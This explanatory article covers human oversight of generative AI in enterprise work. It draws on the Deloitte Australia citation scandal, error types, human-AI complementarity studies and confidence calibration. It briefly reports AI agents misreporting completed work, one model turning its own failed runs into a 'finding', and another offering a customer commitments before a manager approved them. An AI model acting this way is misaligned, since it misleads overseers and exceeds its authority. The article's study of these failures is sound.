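# Human oversight of generative AI outputs in enterprise work: plausibility checks, guardrails and whether models can flag their own errors

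## What oversight of AI outputs is meant to catch

Generative AI is software that produces text, figures, images or computer code in response to a written request. Organisations use it to draft reports, summarise contracts, answer customers and write programs, and they usually promise that a person checks the result. This is commonly called having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review, approve or correct an AI output before it takes effect. How useful a check is depends on what can be wrong with an output and which of those faults the check can reveal. One consultancy report from 2025 contained many of these faults.

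### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte Australia to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software the government uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, had footnotes citing several works that did not exist.

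Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed this by reading. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) recounts that he came across a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of it, and its title was outside her field. He told the Associated Press that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". On 22 August a journalist sent an academic's findings to the department, and a deputy secretary there, Tania Rishniw, passed them to Deloitte the same day (*Urgent response requested*, Rishniw, 2025). Crawford had confirmed that neither of the two books attributed to her existed. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also seemed not to exist. An article by Terry Carney was real but had a different title, and the journalist thought it undermined the recommendation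 it was cited to support. Deloitte disputed that. Five days later, a further query followed about a quotation from a federal court judge, which Deloitte had cited to paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that does not contain those paragraphs.

People had checked this report before it came out. Files that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released as *TCF Assurance Review* (2025) include a list of twelve corrections that an official sent to Deloitte three days before the report's date. Nine are about broken web links, three are about page numbers, and none is about whether the cited works exist.

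According to the firm's first account, Deloitte's own staff had also checked the work. In a letter of 2 September, released by the Department of Finance as *Deloitte Letter* (2025), the firm said its team had used AI tools at the very end of the job to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. It said the team was trained to check outputs against source materials, and that its review had corrected some errors but not all. Six weeks later, the firm's chief executive wrote in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two letters are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because reviewers who miss an invented book need a better method, whereas skipping the review is a discipline problem.

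The department then checked the references one by one. Besides the invented works, it found misspelt and transposed names, a Senate report attributed to the wrong committee, and policies that had since changed. The check still missed some errors. Deloitte had given the wrong number for an Ombudsman's report in five footnotes, and the department's checker flagged three of them but marked the other two "Accurate". Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, a little under A$98,000. A corrected report went online on 3 October, and the department replaced that version in February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

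### Why wrong text reads as smoothly as right text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

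P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". In training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it assigns high probability to the token that came next in a very large body of text. Further training pushes the answers towards ones that people or automatic graders score well, and much of that scoring gives more credit to a lucky guess than to no answer.

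The Crawford footnotes closely match this description. Her real book is *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*, from the Federation Press. The footnotes invented two others, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* and *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion*, and attributed them to the same publisher. The author, the publisher and the first five words of each title are correct, and the remaining words are plausible for a legal scholar's book. If each word in an eight-word title had a one-in-three chance given the words before it, the whole title would have a chance of one in 6,561, but no single word would look odd.

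That calculation does not involve checking a library catalogue. Grammar, tone and footnote layout recur millions of times in the training text, so a model reproduces them very reliably. But the training text may mention that a particular professor wrote a particular book only a handful of times, or never. The form therefore comes out right even where the content is wrong. Readers are used to relying on vague or clumsy wording as a sign of shaky knowledge, which it often is with human authors, but they mostly can't do this with a model's text. Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an opinion essay whose byline also lists three AI tools, argues that people outside their own expertise take polish as evidence of correctness because they have no other standard to apply.

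Many current systems can search the web or read documents before they answer. The retrieved text becomes part of the input and makes a correct answer much more likely, but the output can still differ from the document. Deloitte says the staff who asked for finished citations had supplied the complete source list along with the drafts.

### Types of error

Such failures are usually called hallucinations, meaning fluent statements by a model that are false or unsupported by the sources supplied to it. The term is broad, but it leaves out some of the errors that cost businesses money.

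The most obvious case is a factual error, such as a market briefing that places a competitor's head office in Lyon when it is in Lille. A claim can also lack support in the supplied source, as when a summary of a customer survey attributes most complaints to late deliveries but the survey had no questions about deliveries. Rudge found invented citations, and the same error occurs when a legal memo relies on a ruling that no court ever gave.

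Arithmetic errors are easier to overlook, since few readers add up a table. A year later, a Deloitte report for the government of Western Australia on merging three universities contained one. Internet users had already found errors in the report, according to Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026). *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how journalists at Guardian Australia then found that an appendix gave the total of two costs as A$399 million, when they add up to A$659 million. Deloitte had disclosed that it used generative AI for research, summaries and proofreading. It is not public whether a model or a person got the sum wrong, but a check has to catch the error in either case.

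Outdated information used to be correct. Deloitte's 2025 report, for example, cited the government's risk management policy as a July 2014 document, though the Department of Finance had updated it in November 2022. An output can also omit something important even if every sentence in it is correct, as when a summary of an office lease gives the rent and the term but leaves out the clause that lets the landlord end it early. The last type, a false report that a task is done, has become more common as companies use AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. An agent might report that all forty suppliers have received the new price list when the mail log shows only thirty-one messages.

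### Grounded and true

An output is grounded when the documents or data supplied for the task support it. An output can be grounded without being true, and vice versa.

A chatbot that answers staff questions from the company handbook can give an answer that is grounded in the handbook but false. If the handbook gives 20 days of annual leave, but the board raised the allowance to 25 last month and nobody has updated the file, the answer "20 days" is one example. A model summarising a supplier's contract might also add something true but ungrounded, such as the fact that the supplier has its headquarters in Rotterdam, when the contract doesn't mention this. A careful reviewer would still query that sentence, because the same process could as easily have produced the wrong city.

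Deloitte implicitly relied on this distinction when it maintained throughout that the errors left its findings and recommendations unaffected. That is possible, since a recommendation can be sound even if its footnote is fictitious, but the client loses the means of checking. Rishniw told the firm that the errors risked undermining the credibility of the analysis. The list of corrections does little to settle whether the findings were affected. The first invented Crawford book was cited in six footnotes to the final report, each with its own page range. Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same chapter from an edited volume and gave no page numbers. It looks as though the sources were found after the sentences had been written.

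### Drift from reality

Errors can be confined to one sentence or build up over many. Drift from reality is the point at which an answer, a conversation or a long task stops matching its sources or the world. It happens because each new token a model generates depends on everything already written, including the mistakes.

Suppose an AI agent is reconciling a month of invoices and reads a total in US dollars as euros. It converts the amount, finds a discrepancy, attributes it to an overpayment, and drafts a letter asking for the money back. Every step after the misreading follows sensibly from the one before. A reviewer who reads only the letter, or checks only that the steps agree with each other, will find nothing wrong, because the error can be seen only by going back to the invoice.

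Drift from reality is different from what data scientists call model drift, in which a model stays the same but becomes less accurate because the incoming data change. For example, a bank trains a fraud detector on card payments from 2023, customers' habits change, and by 2026 the detector misses more fraud than it used to. This happens over months and across thousands of cases, and the bank can detect it by tracking average accuracy. Drift from reality happens within a single piece of work, possibly within minutes, and average accuracy can look excellent while it does. Monitoring for model drift is therefore not enough to catch the problem in the invoice case.

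### The chain of checks

An organisation can place several checks between the model and whoever relies on the work. The model's output may include a warning sign, such as low stated confidence, a note that it found no source, or an abstention (declining to answer). A guardrail is an automated check, such as looking up every citation in a database, that passes, blocks, repairs or escalates an output before it reaches a user. A second model or a human reviewer can also read the output. After release, an auditor can thoroughly check a sample of finished work, which is too late for the work sampled but shows the organisation what the earlier checks missed. A fault that passes every check and reaches whoever uses the work is called an escaped error.

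The errors a check can catch depend mostly on what it compares the output with. The table shows what each check can catch in principle, not how well it works in practice.

| Type of error | Needed for comparison | Model's own signal | Automated check | Second model | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | An independent record | Sometimes | Only for facts held in a database | With search | With subject knowledge, or time to look it up |
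| Claim unsupported by the source | The source | Sometimes | Yes, by comparing texts | With the source | With the source open |
| Invented citation | A catalogue | Sometimes | Yes, by lookup | With search | By lookup, or by knowing the field |
| Arithmetic slip | The input figures | Sometimes | Yes, by recalculating | If it recalculates | If they recalculate |
| Outdated information | The current version | Rarely | If records carry dates | With search | If they follow the subject |
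| Omission | The full source, or a list of required items | Rarely | For fixed items only | With the source | With the source open |
| False report of a finished task | Logs, or the result itself | Sometimes | Yes, from the logs | With the logs | By looking at the result |

An auditor with enough time and good records could catch all seven types of error. The model's confidence is least useful for detecting outdated information, which matched the text the model was trained on, and omissions, because there is no sentence to give a low confidence score.

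An additional check helps only if it catches errors the other checks miss. If three checks each miss one error in five and their misses are independent, 0.8% of errors escape (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three miss the same errors, 20% escape. The Deloitte case is close to the second figure. The official who tested the links was checking the form of the citations, which can be correct even when the book is invented. Looking up each title in a library catalogue would have caught the invented book, but a lookup can't catch a real article cited for a point it disputes. Someone has to read the article to catch that.

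A check may also exist only in the policy document. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, describe a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries. Of those who use AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it. This figure measures how many people had done so, not how often they did it. In the same survey, 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own, so the next reviewer would not know there was anything special to look for.

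### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Relying on people to check automated work was a problem long before language models. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about process plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people need to use a skill to keep it, and an operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller gets little practice at controlling the plant. The operator will also probably have to take over when something unusual has happened and the job is harder than normal.

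Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking operators to monitor machines. A company installs a machine because it does the work better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the work properly. When the machine weighs more factors than a person can follow, the operator cannot retrace the decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. A manager with half an hour to review a forty-page AI draft is in much the same position.

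Someone reviewing a report can stop and open the source, whereas a plant operator may have only seconds to act. But an AI draft already looks finished, which encourages automation bias, when people accept a machine's output without enough checking or miss what it left out. Office workers also lose practice, as plant operators do. Stein imagines a hiring manager who lets an AI system summarise and rank applications, reads fewer of them each year, and slowly becomes unsure what a strong candidate looks like. Rudge could dismiss a book at a glance because he knew the literature it was supposed to belong to. People get that knowledge by reading the literature and compiling footnotes from it, and Deloitte used AI for work that included the footnotes.

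## Dividing the work between the model and the person

How hard an output is to check depends on what the organisation asked the model to do. A reviewer can see in a minute whether a letter matches a decision a colleague has already made. If the model also made the decision, the reviewer may have to work through the whole case again. Companies often settle who does what with the slogan that AI will augment their staff, not replace them. The slogan combines three claims, and only one is about whether a person improves the result.

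### What "augment, not replace" can mean

The idea of dividing work between people and computers is much older than generative AI. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider imagined people setting the goals and judging the results while computers did the routine work. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) is named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson argued that researchers and companies put too much effort into machines that imitate people. Such machines can replace workers, who then lose bargaining power, whereas machines that help people do new things leave them with skills that employers still need. He called this a trap because those who gain from replacing workers also gain the power to keep doing it.

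That is an ethical argument about how firms and governments should use the technology. An MIT policy brief, *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*, makes a similar argument. PYMNTS's *MIT Says AI Development Should Help the Workplace, Not Control It* quotes a passage from the brief saying that AI could let nurses, electricians and teachers do more expert work, which would raise their pay and reduce inequality. An experiment can't refute an aim like this, but it can show what people would have to give up to pursue it.

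The slogan can also be a forecast that AI will change most jobs and eliminate few. Oliver Wyman's *Why Enterprises Need Human-First AI* predicts that companies which use AI to extend what their staff can do will outgrow those that use it to cut headcount. The consultancy has an interest in the answer, and its article gives little data. Models are also taking on more work. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects that an AI agent completes to a standard a paying client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% when the index came out, and Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. According to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026), MIT researchers expect AI to succeed 80–95% of the time on most tasks they studied by 2029, but only at a "minimally sufficient" quality. These figures measure performance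 on tasks and projects rather than effects on jobs. A job consists of many tasks, and its future also depends on how much more of the work customers buy once it gets cheaper.

The remaining claim is that a person and a model together outperform either alone, which researchers call complementarity or synergy. This is the claim that matters for oversight, because anyone who puts a human in the loop assumes that the human improves the result.

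### Testing the pair against each alone

A proper test needs three measurements on the same task: people alone, the model alone, and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / s

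Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. A positive g means the pair did better.

| Pair compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
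| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people a good deal, but on average the pair did slightly worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random result from the pair would beat a random result from the better party about 44% of the time. In decision tasks people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

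Simple arithmetic shows how a reviewer can make things worse. Say the model is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly changes a share *f* of its right answers. The pair's accuracy is then

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

and the reviewer helps only if (1 − a)c is larger than a × f. A model that is right 95% of the time makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers. A reviewer who fixes half of them gains 25 answers, and loses the whole gain by spoiling 25 of the 950 right ones, which is 2.6%. With a model that is right 73% of the time, the same reviewer could spoil 18% of the right answers and still break even.

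Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model's answers, four percentage points worse than the model alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model's answers, 17 points better than the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, human checks become less useful as models overtake the people doing the checking, unless those people check something the model is bad at.

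In more than 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. The negative result therefore applies mostly to this arrangement, which is also what most companies mean by a human in the loop. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few results the interval is wide, from −0.42 to 0.87.

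Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, from only 171 results). Pairs did better where people and AI handled different sub-tasks, but this is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data. The team checked 30 papers by hand at each step, which it calls "a sanity check".

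Both analyses use a demanding baseline, which is whichever of the person or the model does better alone. An organisation can learn which is better only by measuring both, and few do. Choosing the higher of two noisy averages after the fact also makes the baseline look slightly better than it is. Still, a company that has never run the model alone on a sample of its own cases can't know whether its reviewers improve the results.

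### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

People are also poor at guessing which tasks a model does well. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. On 18 tasks within the model's range, mostly about inventing and launching a product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Graders rated their work about 32% higher, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

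The researchers deliberately chose one other task that was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to recommend a brand strategy from a spreadsheet and interview notes, and an important clue was in the interviews. GPT-4 handled the numbers properly but missed the clue. Consultants without AI got the answer right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those using GPT-4 and 60% for those who had also received a short introduction to writing prompts.

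Current models would probably get that case right, but it still matters that specialists doing familiar work could not tell that this task was different. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary a "jagged frontier" because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The experiment compared consultants with and without AI, so it shows how much the model helped or hurt people but provides little evidence about synergy.

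### Current models on everyday office work

By late 2026, the strongest models did better than many people at ordinary office tasks. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) simulates companies in which an AI agent holds a job for one working day while other language models play its colleagues. Each task has a list of things the agent must do or avoid doing. The researchers also put 54 business and finance professionals in the same role.

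Of the 54 people, 21 worked through the same eight tasks, using an AI assistant for half of the tasks. They met 39.6% of the checks alone and 59.6% with the assistant. OpenAI's Astra 6.2, working by itself, met 79.1%. The other 33 people always had the assistant and met 58.7% of the checks across 28 tasks. On those tasks, Astra 6.2 met 93.7% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 met 89.3%, but three of the eleven models did no better than the people.

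The participants were at a disadvantage because they had never seen the company before and their clock ran eight times faster than real time. Their assistant also used an older model, Astra 6, and could not open spreadsheets or documents. Astra 6 working alone with full access met 85.0% of the checks on those 28 tasks, so the missing tools likely account for some of the gap. Nobody in the study reviewed the finished work of a full-strength agent, so the study doesn't show whether such a reviewer would have helped.

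The types of error are more useful than the totals for deciding how to divide the work. On technical checks, such as getting figures right, the average agent passed 95% and the people passed 69%. On checks of discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence, the average agent passed 57% and the people passed 56%. In one task, an advertiser's slot had fallen through. Astra 6.2 rebuilt the schedule correctly, but in two of three attempts it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. It was also inconsistent across tasks, fully solving 84.0% of them at least once in three attempts but only 50.0% every time.

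Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, held models to the standard it applies to its own employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models real tasks from the office, including designing charts and planning experiments, and scored the results against a list of requirements. A score of 100% meant Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best two models averaged 65%. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

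In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. None of the six, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first in CoworkerBench, met the employee standard on any task. An output that meets most of the requirements can still save time, but someone has to find the part that is wrong. So far, Epoch has partly automated only one task, basic chart-making, which Hong and colleagues dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time.

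These results are compatible. Barres and colleagues chose technically easy tasks and compared models with people working under a handicap, while Epoch's tasks needed more judgement and had to be done to a professional standard. Together, the results suggest giving the model the well-defined parts of a job and leaving people to decide what matters and what the organisation commits to.

### Three ways to arrange the work

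Ozturk and Hartzel (2026), in *Beyond the Principle*, studied generative AI in eight organisations and found three patterns for dividing the work. In what they call AI Recommendation, the model produces an answer and the person who wanted it verifies it. In AI-Supported Work, people do the core of the job and the model contributes at set points. In AI-Led Workflows, the model carries out a series of steps while people approve the work at certain points and handle exceptions. Ozturk and Hartzel link six characteristics of a task to the pattern that organisations consider workable, and conclude that applying one form of oversight to everything fails. Their evidence is what the organisations reported, so it doesn't measure error rates.

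Each pattern needs something different from the person, and this already limits where it can work. The table takes one invented case for each.

| Arrangement | Example | Suits tasks where | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends | A payroll officer asks which tax code applies to a new employee | The user knows the subject, or can look the answer up quickly | The user asks because they don't know, and so can't verify the answer |
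| AI supports | A credit analyst writes a loan memo, and the model drafts the section on the industry | Errors are costly, and some of the relevant facts are not in any file | Cases are many and routine, so the checkpoints turn into signatures |
| AI leads | The model matches invoices to orders and pays them, and people approve large sums | Rules are clear, records are complete, and the organisation can reverse a mistake | An error looks like a normal case and never triggers an exception |

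The last failure is the most worrying because nobody sees it happen. An agent that reads dollars as euros can produce a normal-sized payment to a real supplier, and no check based on payment size will stop it.

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) also starts from the task and proposes that its features should decide the AI's role. In the interview study *Organizing Around AI*, engineers and managers used AI directly on their core work where they could verify the result. They also gave it supporting tasks, such as summarising and sorting, around the judgements they made themselves.

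Staff can also work differently from the arrangement on paper. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of human in the loop. Centaurs divide the task between themselves and the model, cyborgs go back and forth with the model throughout, and self-automators hand over the whole task and pass on the result. All three might record that a person reviewed the output.

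The order of the steps matters too. *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* (Burnham) describes research arguing that AI changes work mainly through how companies group tasks and hand them between people and machines. If a person and a model alternate through a ten-step process, there are nine handovers, and someone has to pick up the work at each one. Giving the model five steps in a row removes most of the handovers, but it also lets an early mistake spread through the rest of those steps.

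### Lessons from early adopters

An MIT working group spent three years studying how companies make these choices. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) summarises interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies, while the group's full paper, also called *Humans in the Loop* (2026), draws on a study of more than twenty. The companies mostly used AI to address three problems: small routine tasks holding up more valuable work, single documents needing input from several kinds of expert, and newcomers taking too long to learn.

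Armstrong and Shah first recommend using AI for tasks that both workers and employers would be glad to lose, since some companies met resistance when they brought it in to help with work that people enjoyed. They warn that people who do a task with AI may not remember how it was done, and want companies to design tools that teach. They recommend preserving teamwork even where one person with a model could manage alone, because colleagues mentor each other and build trust. Screens should show staff what the system is doing and why, without overloading them.

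Two of the lessons directly concern oversight. Users still need to know enough about the subject to scrutinise the model's output. Armstrong and Shah also want each worker to answer for what they submit, because a worker can use AI to produce something impressive without understanding it. The group drew these lessons from interviews and did not test them against a comparison group. But the interviews and the experiments both indicate that people work better with a model when they know the subject.

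The full paper finds that work is shifting from doing tasks to supervising them. Supervision can be interesting, like running a power station, or tedious, like reading machine output all day. Bainbridge's warning about lost practice applies to both kinds of work.

### Full automation or a person in the loop

There is a serious case for leaving people out. Where the AI was better alone, giving a person the last word made decisions worse on average, and a reviewer also costs money and takes time. Managers often reject a model because it makes mistakes, when they should compare it with their current process. If clerks code expense claims correctly 95% of the time and a model does so 97% of the time, rejecting the model for its errors keeps the less accurate process. According to MIT Sloan's *Future of Work*, Paul Cheek of MIT argues in his book *No One Works Here* that companies lose ground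 to competitors when they keep people in decisions that AI can make more efficiently. A nominal reviewer may even do harm, because colleagues who handle the work later are less careful when they believe somebody has checked it.

One reason to keep people involved is that an average success rate doesn't show how errors are distributed or how serious they are. A model can repeat the same mistake in every similar case before anyone notices, whereas a hundred clerks would make different mistakes. A 97% success rate is also not reassuring if the other 3% includes a family wrongly refused a payout. People hear things that are never recorded in the file, such as a customer mentioning on the phone that her husband has died. They can also have the authority to make promises, while models still make promises they have no authority to make. Finally, someone has to be able to do the work when the system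 fails.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in its press release *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month* (2024) that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in *Klarna Turns From AI to Real Person Customer Service* that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Oliver Wyman says that several large firms have quietly rehired after AI layoffs, but names none of them.

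Neither the model nor the person is the better choice for whole jobs. It is better to divide the work according to which parts the model does more reliably than the people available, and how much harm a mistake in each part would do.

### An insurance-claims letter

A home insurer has to answer a customer whose pipe burst in March. She has claimed £6,200, of which £4,900 is for the kitchen and £1,300 for the bathroom next door. The assessor thinks the bathroom damage came from a slow leak, which the policy excludes. The excess, the part of any claim that customers pay themselves, is £350.

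| Part of the letter | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name, policy number, dates | Ordinary software, from the database | The record exists, so nothing needs to generate it |
| Summary of what happened | Model drafts, handler checks | Drafting suits the model, and the handler has the assessor's report open |
| Whether the policy covers the bathroom | Handler decides; the model may list the relevant clauses | A wrong refusal is costly, and the evidence is open to dispute |
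| Amount payable | Ordinary software | £4,900 − £350 = £4,550, and a formula gets it right every time |
| Explanation of the refusal | Model drafts from the handler's written reasons | The model writes clearly, but the reasons must be the real ones |
| Payment date, or any goodwill offer | Handler, within set limits | It commits the company |
| How to complain | Fixed text from the legal department | There is nothing to gain from new wording |
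| Tone, and the decision to send | Handler | The handler may know about the customer's circumstances |

The order of the work matters as much as how it is divided. The handler decides about the bathroom and writes two lines of reasons before the model drafts anything, so a fluent draft can't influence the decision. The handler then only has to check that the letter matches the decision, the amount and the assessor's report. If the model drafted first, the handler would be in the same position as the consultants with the brand strategy case, reading a persuasive answer that might have missed the decisive detail.

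The same insurer might sensibly choose the opposite for cracked windscreens. It gets thousands of these claims a month, most are for similar small sums, and a photograph and an invoice are usually enough to decide them. The model could read the documents, approve the payment and write the letter, while a handler takes every refusal and any claim above a limit. Refusals still go to a person because a wrong one would cost the customer money, while a wrong payment costs the company a few hundred pounds.

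## Asking a model how sure it is

An insurer that lets a model approve windscreen claims needs to know which approvals might be wrong, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the model. It can attach a percentage to its answer, soften the wording ("this probably falls under section 4"), or abstain. The model generates all of these responses the same way it generates the answer. A stated confidence of 90% is usually not based on a count of how often the model was right in similar cases. It may still help predict whether the answer is correct, and researchers can measure how well it does so.

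### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. A model that answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence each time and gets 70 right is poorly calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. In this example all the answers fall into one group, so the error is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

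Now suppose the model gives 70% confidence every time and again gets 70 answers right. Its calibration error is zero, but nobody can use the score to decide which answers to check, because the 30 wrong answers have the same score as the 70 right ones. The score has no discrimination, meaning it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure discrimination with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect.

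The four models below are invented, and each gets 70 of 100 answers right. The last column assumes that a reviewer has time to check 50 answers and starts with those the model is least sure of.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Errors the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.50 | About 15 of 30 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | About 15 of 30 |
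| 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 50% for the rest (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 | 25 of 30 |
| 98% for the same 50 answers, 90% for the rest | 0.24 | 0.74 | 25 of 30 |

The last model has the worst calibration error of the four, but it is much more useful than the one that always states 70%. A company that has learned that the last model's "90%" means 50% can adjust for it, but no adjustment can make a constant 70% show which answers are more likely to be right. Calibration matters when the company uses the stated figure in a calculation. If a wrong approval costs £1,000, the expected loss per approval is £100 when a stated 90% is accurate and £300 when the true figure is 70%.

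A company can test hedges and refusals the same way. For example, it can compare the accuracy of answers that contain "probably" with that of answers that don't. Declining to answer works like a confidence threshold, except that the user can't see where the threshold is.

### What early models could do

The best-known early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They posed multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read off the probability the model assigned to each letter, rather than asking it to state a percentage. In the largest models, these probabilities matched well with how often each option was correct, and the match improved with model size. However, replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

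For open questions, the team had the model propose an answer and then measured the probability it assigned to that answer being true. These probabilities separated right from wrong answers to a useful degree, and did so better when the model was first shown several of its own attempts. The task was harder than multiple choice because models tended to rate their own answers as plausible. The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. A predictor trained on trivia questions could partly tell which maths and coding questions the model would get right, but its percentages were unreliable for those subjects.

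Most of those models had only learned to continue text, while the assistants that companies use have gone through further training. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human ratings looked miscalibrated, although a single adjustment to the sharpness of their probabilities corrected much of the problem. The effects of a newer kind of training are harder to undo. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and receives a reward for each correct answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. But afterwards the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50), and on six unfamiliar sets of questions the calibration error grew from 0.40 to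 0.46.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucination to how models are scored. They asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation has two parts. A model learns patterns in its initial training on text, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will invent at least 20% of birthdays at this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than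 abstaining. Of ten popular tests that the team examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at best. A model that abstains when unsure will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses, and developers tune their models to rank well.

The proposed repair is to print a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention earns nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

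p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points and should answer. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. At exactly 75% the two choices are equal. A threshold of 0.9 makes a mistake cost 9 points, and a threshold of zero brings back ordinary grading.

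Different uses call for different levels of caution, and without a stated threshold the model has no basis for choosing between them. Stating the threshold also lets an examiner ask the same questions at several values of *t* and check whether the error rate falls as *t* rises.

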